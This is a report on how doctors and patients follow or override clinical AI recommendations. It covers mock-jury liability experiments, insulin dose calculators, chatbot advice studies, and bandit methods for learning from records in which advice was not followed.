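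When the AI had flagged the abnormality that the radiologist missed, participants sided with the plaintiff in 72.9 percent of judgements about the brain bleed and 78.7 percent of those about the cancer (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*). When the AI had missed it too, the figures were 50.0 and 63.5 percent, according to *ai radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by AZmed, a company that sells radiology AI. *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (Brown University, 2025) gives the brain bleed figure for cases where no AI was used, and describes how telling participants how often the AI was wrong affected their judgements.

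| What participants read about the brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff |
|---|---|
| No AI was involved | Over 56% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% |
| The AI also missed it, with the share of its negative results that are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI flagged it | 72.9% |
| The AI flagged it, but half of its positive results are false alarms | 48.8% |

Bernstein attributes the harsher judgements to a belief that AI "gets everything perfect". That may be partly why, but a radiologist who dismissed a warning also had more reason to look again than one who received none. Even if half of the AI's flags are false alarms, a flagged scan has an even chance of showing a bleed, which most people would consider worth a second look.

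Telling mock jurors the AI's error rates does not remove a radiologist's incentive to agree with the AI. Disclosure lowered the share of jurors who sided with the plaintiff by about a third, whether the AI had flagged the bleed or missed it. With or without disclosure, jurors were nearly one and a half times as likely to side with the plaintiff when the radiologist had disagreed with the AI as when the two had agreed.

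In a follow-up study described in Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*, 75 percent of mock jurors blamed a radiologist who missed the bleed after reading the flagged scan once, and 53 percent blamed one who missed it after reading the scan twice. Double reading may therefore protect radiologists in court, but it takes up some of the time that AI is supposed to save. If radiologists did the first reading before seeing the AI's output, there would also be a record of what they were inclined to conclude without it.

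The AI was right in every case where it disagreed with the radiologist, which is realistic for a lawsuit but not for medical practice. A radiologist who correctly dismisses a false alarm harms nobody, so nearly all the overrides that reach court are ones that went badly. The participants also gave their opinions individually, without the expert witnesses and group discussion of a real trial.

### Mock juries and treatment advice

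When a doctor declines treatment advice, there may be no later scan to prove who was right, as there can be with a missed bleed. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked a sample of American adults to judge a doctor who was treating a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug or a non-standard dose five times as high. The doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable doctor could have made that decision.

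In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with American adults, German adults and German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts instead of a lay jury. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability.

| What the doctor gave | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
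|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, against the AI's advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Non-standard dose, as the AI advised | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, against the AI's advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The journal prints 60.07 for the German physicians' highest rating, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

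In the first experiment, doctors gained 1.22 points for giving the dose the AI recommended, whichever dose that was, and 0.68 points for giving the standard dose, whatever the AI recommended. Following the AI therefore earned them nearly twice as many points as following standard practice.

When the AI recommended the standard dose, both considerations favoured following it, and doctors who accepted the advice were rated much higher than those who rejected it. When it recommended the non-standard dose, the two considerations conflicted. In 2020, doctors who accepted that advice were still rated slightly higher, but in the later samples the ratings for accepting and rejecting it were statistically equivalent. The equivalence test was designed to exclude only differences of medium size or larger, so there may still have been a small difference.

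Tacconelli and colleagues regard their American results as a successful replication. The pattern recurred, but the effect of the AI's endorsement fell from 1.22 points to 0.42. People may have become less impressed by AI between 2020 and 2023, or the two teams may have recruited and screened participants differently enough to explain the change. Among German adults, the endorsement mattered less than whether the dose was standard.

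The experiments tested only one way of overriding standard advice, which was to give five times the standard dose. A doctor who notices that a patient is frail would more often give less. The scenarios varied only the recommendation and the decision, so they also cannot show whether a good reason, such as a documented bedside observation, would have protected the doctor.

### The incentive to follow doubtful advice

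A doctor's legal risk depends on how likely a treatment is to harm the patient and how likely a court is to blame the doctor if it does. Tobia and colleagues point out that a doctor who is confident the advice will do harm should give the likelihood of harm more weight than the likelihood of blame. But the two can conflict even when the doctor is certain.

Take the earlier example in which software recommends treatment A for everybody, and suppose a doctor knows that her patients are frail. Treatment A fails in 70 percent of frail patients and treatment B in 50 percent. Suppose every failure leads to a lawsuit, and borrow the rates from the brain-bleed experiment, so that doctors lose 50 percent of cases if they agreed with the AI and 72.9 percent if they did not. Out of 100 frail patients:

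- If she follows the advice, 70 treatments fail and she loses 35 cases.
- If she overrides it, 50 treatments fail and she loses about 36.

Overriding would spare 20 patients a failed treatment but slightly increase the doctor's legal risk. If only some of the patients sue, she would lose proportionally fewer cases whether or not she overrides. At these rates, an override reduces her legal risk only if it reduces harm by more than 31 percent. The rates come from mock jurors' views on a missed diagnosis, so the real threshold for treatment decisions could be quite different.

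This is harder for a doctor who acts on private information, because the software's advice is on file and what she noticed may not be. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites a recommendation that clinicians should have, and record, reasons for accepting or rejecting advice other than that the system produced it. The review also cites a September 2026 article by Sokol, which reports that the body handling negligence claims against England's National Health Service has received its first claims that name AI as a possible factor.

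Legal pressure can also lead to unnecessary care. Bernstein worries that radiologists will order further scans to protect themselves whenever an AI flags something they consider normal. Doctors may also restrict AI to uses that don't expose them to legal trouble. According to *Legal and ethical reflections on the use of artificial intelligence*, a review of cancer care, doctors prefer to use AI to confirm their own work while the law remains undeveloped. Software used only for confirmation would rarely change treatment.

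No one knows how much any of this changes real decisions. The mock-jury experiments measured what jurors think, and no one has yet randomised doctors to different liability rules to see whether they override recommendations less often. *Translating AI to the Bedside with Physician Buy-In* found only three studies of physicians' views that dealt with malpractice and four that dealt with liability.

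### Who should be liable

The American Medical Association wants to move some of the liability away from doctors. In October 2026 it published a framework that divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*). The framework also targets indemnification clauses, which can make one party to a contract pay the other's legal costs.

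In November the association called for federal and state laws to protect physicians when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. It argues that an AI might base a plausible recommendation on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis, and that the physician might have no way to check what it used (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The association also wants hospitals and insurers to be responsible for harm from products they require doctors to use, and AI companies to carry liability insurance and disclose their products' limitations.

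An Alabama wrongful-death case involving software that screened for heart abnormalities illustrates the association's complaint. The developer escaped liability because its licence left final medical decisions to doctors, who were free to override the software.

The argument against a legal shield for doctors also starts from their freedom to reject bad advice after examining the patient, which the developer cannot do. If doctors faced no consequences for carrying out unsound recommendations, they would have less reason to check them, and automation bias could get worse. A patient could also end up without compensation if the law protected the doctor while a licence protected the developer. The association's proposals on insurance and vendors' responsibility would address the lack of compensation, but not doctors' weaker incentive to check recommendations.

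A shield could also increase the pressure to follow advice. As Bettelheim describes it, the proposal protects a doctor who follows wrong advice from the AI, but it is not clear that it would cover one who wrongly overrides the AI. If it does not, a doctor in the example of the frail patients would lose no cases by following the advice but would still lose about 36 by overriding it. A law meant to protect clinical judgement would also need to cover reasonable overrides.

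### The right to review and reject advice

American and European rules both assume that a clinician can disagree with the software. The review condition in the FDA guidance described at the start (current version January 2026) applies to the software and does not require clinicians to review anything. The guidance exempts some software from device regulation, but not software that analyses medical images, so the radiology AI in the mock trials would count as a device. In November 2026 FDA was considering whether AI-enabled devices need a new regulatory framework. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, was urging the agency to keep its current approach to evaluating generative AI.

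Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is more explicit. It applies to high-risk systems, which include AI medical devices that need outside certification. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard, override or reverse an output. These duties did not yet bind device makers in late 2026. They were originally due to apply to medical devices from August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay to August 2028.

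Neither set of rules gives courts a standard for deciding when an override was reasonable. The AI Act does require organisations that use high-risk systems to give the people overseeing them the necessary training, authority and support, the last of which the Dutch clinicians said they lacked.

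## Patients who do not follow the advice

A competent adult can refuse treatment for any reason, including one that the doctor considers foolish. Patients who reject an algorithm's recommendation therefore do not have to defend their decision, and they are the ones who live with the result. A doctor who rejects the recommendation may have to defend that decision in court.

Patients know things that a doctor can learn only by asking, such as how sick a tablet makes them feel, what they are about to eat, and whether they can afford the next packet. They also decide what counts as a good result. Someone who stops a blood pressure drug because it makes her too dizzy to work on a ladder accepts higher blood pressure so that she can keep her job, but her decision would look like a mistake in a trial that measured only blood pressure.

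Most patients decide at home whether to follow advice, and nobody records the advice or their response. Insulin dose calculators are an exception, because the device often stores both.

### How a calculator suggests an insulin dose

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they inject it or wear a pump. Too little insulin damages the eyes, kidneys and nerves over years, and too much can make a person lose consciousness within hours. Many pumps and phone apps suggest a dose before each meal, and the patient decides without a clinician present whether to take it.

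*LSTMs and Deep Residual Networks for Carbohydrate and Bolus Recommendations* describes a typical calculator. The patient enters their current glucose level and the grams of carbohydrate they are about to eat. The pump keeps track of how much insulin is still active from earlier doses. It also stores the patient's target glucose and two personal settings: how many grams of carbohydrate one unit of insulin covers, and how far one unit lowers glucose. In simplified form:

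dose = carbohydrate / grams covered per unit + (current glucose − target) / fall per unit − active insulin

*Simulation-Based Evaluation of Treatment Adjustment to Exercise in Type 1 Diabetes* assumes that, for a typical patient, one unit of insulin covers 15 grams of carbohydrate and lowers glucose by 20 mg/dl. Suppose this patient has a glucose level of 180 mg/dl and a target of 120 mg/dl, is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate, and still has 1 unit of insulin active.

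- The meal needs 60 / 15 = 4 units.
- Bringing glucose down to the target needs (180 − 120) / 20 = 3 units.
- The active insulin already supplies 1 unit.

The calculator suggests 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 units.

Calculators differ in how they treat active insulin. Buchanan, Zabinsky and colleagues note in *Comparison of Insulin Pump Bolus Calculators Reveals Wide Variation in Dose Recommendations* that manufacturers have no standard formula. According to DiabetesNet's *bolus calculator* page, most calculators do not subtract surplus active insulin from the part of the dose that covers a meal. Suppose the same patient eats 60 grams at bedtime with glucose already at 120 and 3 units active. A calculator that subtracts active insulin from the whole dose suggests 1 unit, and one that does not subtract it from the meal part suggests 4. If the patient has finished absorbing the previous meal, 4 units would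 bring glucose down to about 60, which is dangerously low. A patient who is advised to take 4 units and takes 1 is therefore taking the dose that another manufacturer's calculator would suggest.

### How often patients change the dose

Groat, Grando and colleagues (2017) downloaded about a month of pump data from each of 19 adults for *Self-Management Behaviors in Adults on Insulin Pump Therapy*. *Glucose Control, Disease Burden, and Educational Gaps* compares the insulin doses a diabetes app suggested with 842 doses its users logged.

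| | Kept the suggested dose | Raised it | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pump users | 85.7% | 7.4% | 6.9% |
| App users | 67.6% | 20.4% | 12.0% |

The pump figures are averages across people who behaved very differently. Eight of the 19 participants kept more than 90 percent of the suggestions, while one changed about half. The group also took 13 percent of its doses without opening the calculator.

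According to DiabetesNet, the diabetes specialist Irl Hirsch suggests that patients may need to change the dose up to a quarter of the time because they know of circumstances that the pump doesn't take into account. Patients gave examples in comments on the website of T1D Exchange, a diabetes organisation. One takes a different dose for steak, nuts or avocado, because fat and protein also affect glucose and the calculator includes only carbohydrate. Another had to adjust after starting to walk a mile or more each morning.

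Patients also depart from the advice for reasons that have less to do with information. *Automated bolus advisor control and usability study (ABACUS)* lists fear of low glucose and difficulty with numbers among the causes of poor control. The pump's log does not show whether a patient took 4 units instead of 6 out of fear or because they were about to go for a run.

In the app data, glucose levels after a changed dose did not differ from those after an accepted one. Well-informed changes would produce this result, so it does not show that the changes achieved nothing. With the settings above, 2 extra units should lower glucose by 40 mg/dl. If glucose still ends up where it does after an accepted dose, something else probably raised it by about 40 mg/dl, and the patient may have expected that. Small changes and noisy measurements could also hide a difference. To distinguish these explanations,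 the app would have to ask patients why they are changing the dose at the time, before they know the result.

*Clinical Evaluation of a Novel CGM-Informed Bolus Calculator* tested a version of the calculator that takes account of whether a glucose sensor shows the level rising or falling, which is some of the information patients had been using. The typical participant took 89 percent of doses exactly as suggested with the standard calculator and 91 percent with the new one, a difference that could be due to chance. Most of the remaining changes must therefore have had other causes. However, the trial had only 25 participants, who changed few doses to begin with, so it could easily have missed a modest improvement.

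Newer pumps adjust insulin automatically, but patients still work around the algorithm. *Physical activity and hybrid closed loop technology in adults*, an interview study, describes people who, to avoid low glucose, took the pump off to exercise or ate carbohydrate without entering it in the pump. Both groups often had high glucose afterwards. Participants wanted a manual override for unusual situations. Their workarounds were probably worse than changing a dose would have been.

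### When the patients are doctors

Finkelstein, Persson and colleagues (2022), in *A Taste of Their Own Medicine*, found that Swedish patients with a doctor in the family followed medication guidelines less closely than other patients. This suggests that lack of understanding is not the main reason patients depart from advice. The study covered 63 guidelines on prescription drugs, such as taking a statin after a heart attack or avoiding certain tranquillisers after the age of 75. These are published guidelines, not software's recommendations for particular patients, but the reasons for departing from them are likely to overlap.

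The data covered 5.9 million people, about 149,000 of whom were doctors or had a doctor as a partner, parent or child. Patients without this access to expertise followed the guidelines 54.4 percent of the time, compared with 50.6 percent for patients with it, after adjustment for age, income, education and other characteristics. When the researchers counted only doctors themselves as experts, the gap grew from 3.8 to 8.4 percentage points.

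The gap also varied with the kind of guideline.

| Guidelines | How much less often patients with access to expertise followed them |
|---|---|
| Start with a narrower antibiotic | 5.2 points |
| Avoid a drug in pregnancy unless clearly needed | 2.3 points |
| Never take a drug in pregnancy | 1.2 points |

This pattern suggests that some departures are informed. Doctors and their families followed the firm warnings about pregnancy more closely than the qualified ones. Among guidelines for older people and for specific diagnoses, the gap was also slightly larger where the evidence was weaker (3.7 versus 3.4 points), though that difference could be due to chance.

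The antibiotic guidelines exist mainly to slow resistance. A doctor's family may understand this and still choose the broader drug, so an informed decision to depart from the guidelines is not necessarily good for other people.

Finkelstein and colleagues tested several rival explanations. Doctors' families are richer, but richer patients generally follow guidelines more, so income should have produced the opposite result. Adjusting for five serious illnesses hardly changed the gap. Doctors' families also take more prescription drugs, perhaps because they are more comfortable with them or can get them more easily. That would explain why they take drugs they should avoid, but not why they were 2.9 points less likely to take drugs that the guidelines recommended.

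Overconfidence is harder to rule out. A doctor may trust her own judgement too much, and her relatives may trust it too. We also can't tell from the records whether the doctor or the patient departed from the guideline, because buying a drug requires both a prescriber and a patient. A physician treating a colleague may defer to them. I think the study is better evidence that ignorance isn't the main cause of non-adherence than that doctors' families choose well, since the researchers did not compare the health of those who followed each guideline with that of those who didn't.

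### Advice that comes with an AI label

Patients might also decline advice because of its source. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* (Rossi, Shamnath and colleagues, 2026) asked 1,185 American adults about six invented situations, such as whether to have a lung biopsy. In each, the recommendation came from a doctor alone, a doctor with a simple risk calculator, or a doctor with AI.

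The table converts the odds ratios the researchers reported into percentages for their model's baseline participant deciding about sepsis treatment for a relative. The percentages exclude undecided answers.

| | Doctor alone | Doctor with risk calculator | Doctor with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusts the recommendation | 90% | 86% | 79% |
| Is likely to act on it | 87% | 89% | 87% |

AI lowered trust much more than it lowered the intention to act. Participants were about as likely to follow a doctor who used AI as a doctor alone. The decision they faced mattered far more than whether the doctor used AI. For a baseline participant, the likelihood of acting fell from 89 to 65 percent when the decision was whether to go home from the emergency room with suspected heart trouble.

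Other experiments also suggest that the AI label hurts patients' opinion of the doctor more than their willingness to follow instructions. In *Effectiveness of Humanized AI Avatars and Messenger Gender for Dental Postprocedure Instructions*, telling people that AI had generated a video about care after dental treatment made them less willing to return to the dentist, but did not significantly change whether they intended to follow the instructions. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, 1,276 adults rated doctors as less competent, trustworthy and empathic if an advertisement or profile mentioned that they used AI, even for administrative work.

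*Effects of Type and Timing of Clinician-Facing AI Support on Patient Trust* describes earlier results as mixed. It cites a proposal by Longoni and colleagues that patients resist algorithms because they believe algorithms neglect what is unique about them. That belief is sometimes correct. A patient who thinks the software has no data on her night shifts is making the same argument as doctors who say they have information the algorithm lacks.

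Some patients would treat AI advice as one opinion among several. *Lower trust in artificial intelligence than physicians* surveyed men whose doctors were monitoring their prostate cancer without treating it. Fewer than 5 percent would reject outright an AI's recommendation to start treatment, but none would fully accept it. Most would consider it and then ask a clinician or do their own research. All of these studies measured what people said they would do.

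### What people do after consulting a chatbot

In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) randomised 12,498 online appointments at a public hospital in Sichuan so that half of the patients received a link to a health chatbot, on average a day before the visit. Patients used the chatbot before 17 percent of the visits for which they had access.

The chatbot attached warnings to 88 percent of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended tests without reservation 94.5 percent of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation could lead to a lawsuit and an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing.

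Doctors' decisions moved in the same direction. The share of visits that ended with a prescription fell by 4.6 percentage points from about 87 percent, and the share with a diagnostic test rose by 2.7 points from about 23 percent. The changes were concentrated among doctors who said they were open to patients' own knowledge.

In a survey after the visit, 84.5 percent of patients with access to the chatbot said they intended to comply fully with the doctor's advice, compared with 90 percent of those without it. Yet hospital records showed no meaningful difference between the groups in whether patients bought the drugs or completed the tests that doctors ordered. The survey result may be unreliable, since only 13 percent of patients responded and the response rate was lower among those with chatbot access. Patients with objections may also have raised them during the visit, so doctors did not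 prescribe drugs that these patients would have declined to buy.

A patient who declines a doctor's prescription after talking to a chatbot is following the chatbot's advice instead of the doctor's. This can be dangerous when the chatbot is wrong. *CARE-Bench* (2026) cites a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 51.6 percent of clear emergencies. In *Behavioral Dynamics of AI Trust and Health Care Delays Among Adults*, 11.6 percent of 2,460 survey respondents said they had put off or cancelled care because of AI advice. The survey does not show how many of them needed that care.

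People readily say they follow chatbots' advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 British adults talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6 percent of those who had discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships reported following its advice. But so did 59.5 percent of a control group who had only chatted about hobbies, so some of the advice counted was evidently very minor. Following the personal advice brought no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. Few studies in this field observe behaviour as Chen and colleagues did, according to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*.

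### Refusing and misunderstanding

People who do not follow advice may have understood and rejected it, or may never have understood it. The Oxford study that Wachter cited to argue against using AI without doctors helps distinguish these two possibilities. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults written cases and asked them to name possible conditions and choose where to seek care. Some used one of three language models from 2024, and the rest used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine.

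| | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models given the whole case | 94.9% |
| Models in conversation with participants | about 69% |
| Participants' final answers | under 34.5% |

The first drop came largely from missing information. Of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, 16 opened with an incomplete description, and only seven of those participants added more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to get emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

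Most of the second drop probably happened because participants couldn't tell which suggestion was right, not because they refused to accept it. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and 34 percent of these were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 39 percent were correct, little better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. They also had no symptoms of their own that could justify rejecting the right answer. The control group did better than the participants with chatbots at naming a condition and about as well at choosing where to seek care.

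Advice can also be too vague to follow or refuse. *CARE-Bench* gives the example of a reply about dizziness that recommended resting at home, going to urgent care under certain conditions, and answering more questions. A person who stayed in bed and one who went to hospital could both claim to have followed it.

The right remedy depends on why the patient did not follow the advice. Clearer advice would help someone who misunderstood it, but the Swedish data suggest that better-informed patients may refuse more often. General warnings do not seem to help with either misunderstanding or refusal. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), an experiment with 500 people, information about the risks of chatbots lowered participants' trust in them but did not make participants more confident about when to rely on them.

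### Asking before advising

Some patients reject a suggestion only because the software did not collect relevant information. Suppose the patient in the insulin example plans to run after lunch and takes 4 units instead of the suggested 6. The log records a rejected suggestion. If the calculator had included a field for exercise and suggested 4 units, the patient would have taken the same dose and the log would have recorded an accepted suggestion. The software could also have used the exercise information in later suggestions.

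The same approach can be used for drug choices, as with PETRUSHKA's questions about side effects. A patient who says at the start that she could not tolerate weight gain can avoid being prescribed a drug that she would decide not to take after reading the leaflet. In Luettgau's trial, giving the model participants' personal details raised the share who reported following its advice from 73.6 to 77.7 percent. That increase is small, and higher compliance is beneficial only if the advice is good.

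Asking patients first cannot prevent every refusal. Patients don't know how much nausea will bother them until they feel it, and some will not admit to a computer that they can't afford a drug. One participant in Bean's study held back information to test whether the model would reach the right answer without it.

### Prescribed but not taken

When a patient refuses a drug without saying so, the medical record may show only that a doctor prescribed it. Finkelstein and colleagues cite an estimate that patients with chronic illnesses in rich countries follow about half of their recommended treatment. Their data include every drug that patients bought from Swedish outpatient pharmacies but not uncollected prescriptions, and a purchase does not prove that the patient took the drug. Even an insulin pump's log is incomplete, because a patient can eat without entering the meal or check glucose on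 a separate meter.

Treating every prescribed drug as taken can make a good drug look worse than it is. Suppose 70 percent of patients recover if they take drug A, 60 percent if they take drug B, and 30 percent if they take neither. Drug A causes nausea, so only half of the patients prescribed it take it, compared with 90 percent for drug B. If those who take each drug are otherwise like those who don't, 50 percent of patients prescribed A will recover, compared with 57 percent of those prescribed B. Software that learned from these prescription records would recommend B to everyone, including patients who could take A without trouble and would do better on it. Data on what patients took would show that A works better when taken, and some learning methods, called bandits, can use such data alongside the recommendation.

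The error can also harm the patient who didn't take the drug. If her blood pressure stays high, her dose will look too low on the record, and software or a doctor may recommend doubling it. If she then goes into hospital, nurses will give her every tablet on the chart, including the doubled dose of a drug her body isn't used to, and her blood pressure could fall dangerously low.

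## Learning from records in which advice was not followed

Software that learns from prescriptions draws wrong conclusions when patients do not take their tablets, but an accurate record of what patients took would not solve the problem by itself. Even if every patient takes exactly what the clinician chooses, and the record of treatments and outcomes is complete, the software can still do worse than the clinicians, because they chose treatments partly on the basis of information that is not in the record.

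### How good clinicians mislead software

In the frailty example, A works in 80 percent of robust patients and 30 percent of frail ones, and B works in 50 percent of both. Suppose clinicians see 1,000 of these patients, judge frailty correctly 80 percent of the time, and do not record their judgments.

| | Got A | A worked | Got B | B worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 robust patients | 400 | 320 | 100 | 50 |
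| 500 frail patients | 100 | 30 | 400 | 200 |
| All, as the record shows them | 500 | 350 (70%) | 500 | 250 (50%) |

The clinicians succeed with 600 of the 1,000 patients, or 60 percent. A naive learner, meaning software that takes the recorded success rates at face value, compares 70 percent with 50 percent, recommends A for everyone and forecasts a success rate of 70 percent. But if everyone gets A, it works in 400 of the robust patients and 150 of the frail ones, or 55 percent overall. That is 15 points below the forecast and 5 points below what the clinicians achieved without the software.

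Treatment A looked so good because four in five of the patients who got it were robust. A bigger database would not help, since a million patients whose treatments were chosen in the same way would give the same 70 percent with a smaller margin of error. The usual check, testing the rule on records that were set aside, would not help either. The same clinicians chose the treatments in those records, so the wrong forecast would pass the test.

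The error can also persist after the advice is put into use. Suppose the advice persuades clinicians to give A to a random half of the patients for whom they prefer B. A works in only 40 percent of those 250 patients, because most of them are frail. In the new records, A works in 450 of 750 patients (60 percent) and B in 125 of 250 (50 percent). Overall success has fallen from 60 to 57.5 percent, yet patients whose clinicians follow the advice still do better than those whose clinicians override it. A hospital that saw these figures might discourage overrides, even though the success rate among the patients given B would have been 10 percentage points lower on A.

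### Three ways to credit an outcome

A *bandit algorithm* learns by trying treatments, observing the outcomes and choosing the better treatment increasingly often. Because it can vary its recommendations at random, hidden facts about patients need not influence what it recommends, but they can still influence what patients take. When somebody doesn't follow a recommendation, the algorithm needs a rule for whether to attribute the outcome to the treatment it recommended or the one the patient took.

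Della Penna, Reid and Balduzzi (2016), in *Compliance-Aware Bandits*, compared three such rules. In one of their examples, a treatment harms everybody, so the algorithm should never recommend it. Half of the patients are rich and healthy, and take the treatment whatever the algorithm recommends. The rest are poor and less healthy, and take it only if the algorithm recommends it. The treatment lowers the chance of a good outcome from 100 to 75 percent for rich patients and from 50 to 25 percent for poor ones.

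Suppose the algorithm has so far recommended the treatment to a random half of the patients. The three rules give these success rates:

| Outcome credited to | Treatment | No treatment | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the algorithm recommended | 50% | 62.5% | Harmful |
| What the patient took | 58.3% | 50% | Beneficial |
| Only cases where the two match | 50% | 50% | None |

Attributing outcomes to the recommendation estimates the intention-to-treat effect. This gives the right answer here, but the apparent harm is 12.5 points instead of 25 because the rich patients take the treatment whether or not it is recommended. As in a trial, the fewer patients follow the recommendations, the longer it takes to detect the difference.

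The rule that credits the treatment taken compares patients who took the treatment with patients who did not, as the naive learner does. All the rich patients took it, so their good health makes the treatment look beneficial. This rule is the best of the three when the two groups are otherwise alike, because it measures the full effect and uses every patient.

The third rule drops patients who did not follow the recommendation. This removes rich patients who took the treatment without being advised to, but keeps those who were advised to take it. The treated group therefore still includes rich patients, while the untreated group has none. Dropping these patients can reduce the distortion, but it seldom removes it, and it wastes data.

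Researchers measure the harm from such mistakes as *regret*, the total shortfall in good outcomes compared with making the best recommendation every time. Recommending the harmful treatment leads to 12.5 fewer good outcomes per 100 patients. An algorithm that attributes outcomes to the treatment taken will settle on that recommendation, so its regret will reach about 125 good outcomes after 1,000 patients and 1,250 after 10,000, and will keep growing without limit. The algorithm does not correct the mistake because the treatment never appears worse than going without it. As more poor patients take the treatment, its apparent success rate falls from 58 percent towards 50, but on average never drops below the 50 percent among patients who go without. If an algorithm attributes outcomes to the recommendation instead, regret grows more and more slowly because mistakes become rare.

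Della Penna and colleagues wanted the speed of the second and third rules without that risk. Their hybrid method runs three bandits, one for each rule, and a fourth that learns from patients' outcomes which of the three gives the best recommendations. If the second and third rules mislead, the fourth bandit comes to favour the one that credits recommendations. A second version adds Thompson sampling, a standard method that picks each treatment with a probability equal to its chance of being the best, given the results so far. This version draws two such picks. It uses Thompson sampling if they agree and the hybrid if they differ, so the second and third rules affect its recommendations only while the evidence is unclear.

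They tested both versions on data from the International Stroke Trial, which gave 19,422 patients aspirin, heparin, both or neither. In simulated trials of 10,000 patients, the first version produced 9.2 more survivors at 14 days than choosing treatments at random (95 percent confidence interval 8.3 to 10.0), and the second produced 8.9 more (8.1 to 9.7). The best standard method, Thompson sampling alone, produced 7.9 more than random choice (7.2 to 8.7).

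The gain over the standard method is thus about one life in 10,000 patients, and the intervals overlap. The researchers also had to make the strong assumption that every patient who departed from the assigned treatment took the opposite one, even if the reason was an administrative problem or a few missed doses. Crediting outcomes to the treatment taken did better than either hybrid in this simulation, but nobody could have known that in advance, and the same rule did much worse in the example of the rich and poor patients.

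### Recommendations as instruments

Randomised recommendations can also serve as an instrument, as village assignment and bed occupancy did in the Sumatran and intensive-care analyses. Ngo, Stapleton and colleagues (2021) point out in *Incentivizing Compliance with Algorithmic Instruments* that randomising a recommendation makes it independent of people's hidden characteristics, but that the recommendation works as an instrument only if it influences which treatment they take.

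The calculation is the same as for the complier effect in a trial. In the example of the rich and poor patients, recommending the treatment lowers the rate of good outcomes by 12.5 points and raises the share who take it from 50 to 100 percent. Dividing −12.5 by 0.5 gives −25 points, which is the treatment's true effect on both groups.

The method is much less reliable when clinicians know which patients will benefit. Suppose the software in the frailty example recommends A or B at random. Recommending B changes nothing, but recommending A leads clinicians to give A to half of the patients for whom they prefer B.

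| Recommendation | Patients who get A | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 75% | 57.5% |
| B | 50% | 60% |

Dividing −2.5 by 0.25 gives −10, which suggests that A is 10 points worse than B. That is true of the patients whose treatment changed, most of whom are frail, but over all patients A is 5 points better. Software that applied the estimate to everyone would always recommend B and forecast a success rate of 65 percent. If clinicians followed its advice, the actual rate would be 50 percent, lower than the naive learner's 55 percent.

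Della Penna (2026), in *What Do We Care About in Bandits with Noncompliance?*, states the assumption that the average advantage of one treatment over another is the same for patients whose treatment changes with the advice as for patients whose treatment does not. Private information about who benefits makes this assumption fail here.

Della Penna's algorithm, BRACE, guards against a different problem, which arises when recommendations barely change treatment. The calculation then divides by a number close to zero, so a little random error produces a huge false effect. BRACE checks whether recommendations influence treatment enough and, if they don't, reports a wide range of possible effects instead of naming a best treatment. In a simulated test where recommendations strongly influenced treatment, it found the best treatment in every run. The check would not catch the error in the frailty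 example, because recommendations there change treatment for a quarter of patients.

The software can avoid the assumption by estimating only which recommendation leads to the best results, with clinicians' overrides included, rather than which treatment is better. In the table, that means comparing 57.5 with 60 percent. Della Penna gives an extreme case in which one message prompts clinicians to use private information that is always right. With that message, treatment succeeds for every patient, while any rule that assigns treatment without the information succeeds for half.

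The answer holds only while clinicians respond to advice as they did in the records the software learned from. Even the best recommendations under the existing workflow can also produce worse results than a different workflow would. In one of Della Penna's simulations, such recommendations scored 0.69, while assigning the best treatment directly would have scored 0.90.

### Earning compliance over time

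Researchers cannot learn a treatment's effect from randomised recommendations if everyone ignores them. Ngo and colleagues designed a method that starts from this situation, when people distrust a treatment and the software has no results to show them.

At first the software recommends nothing. Patients who believe in the treatment take it, sceptics do not, and the software records both groups' outcomes. The comparison is biased, because the believers may have been healthier to begin with. But if the treated group does better by more than bias could plausibly explain, the treatment must work.

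In the next stage, the software recommends the treatment to a small, randomly chosen share of people whatever the early results were. Everyone else gets the recommendation only if the early results were overwhelmingly favourable. A sceptic who gets a recommendation cannot tell whether they were chosen at random or the early results were favourable. If the random share is small enough, favourable results are likely enough to make following the advice worthwhile.

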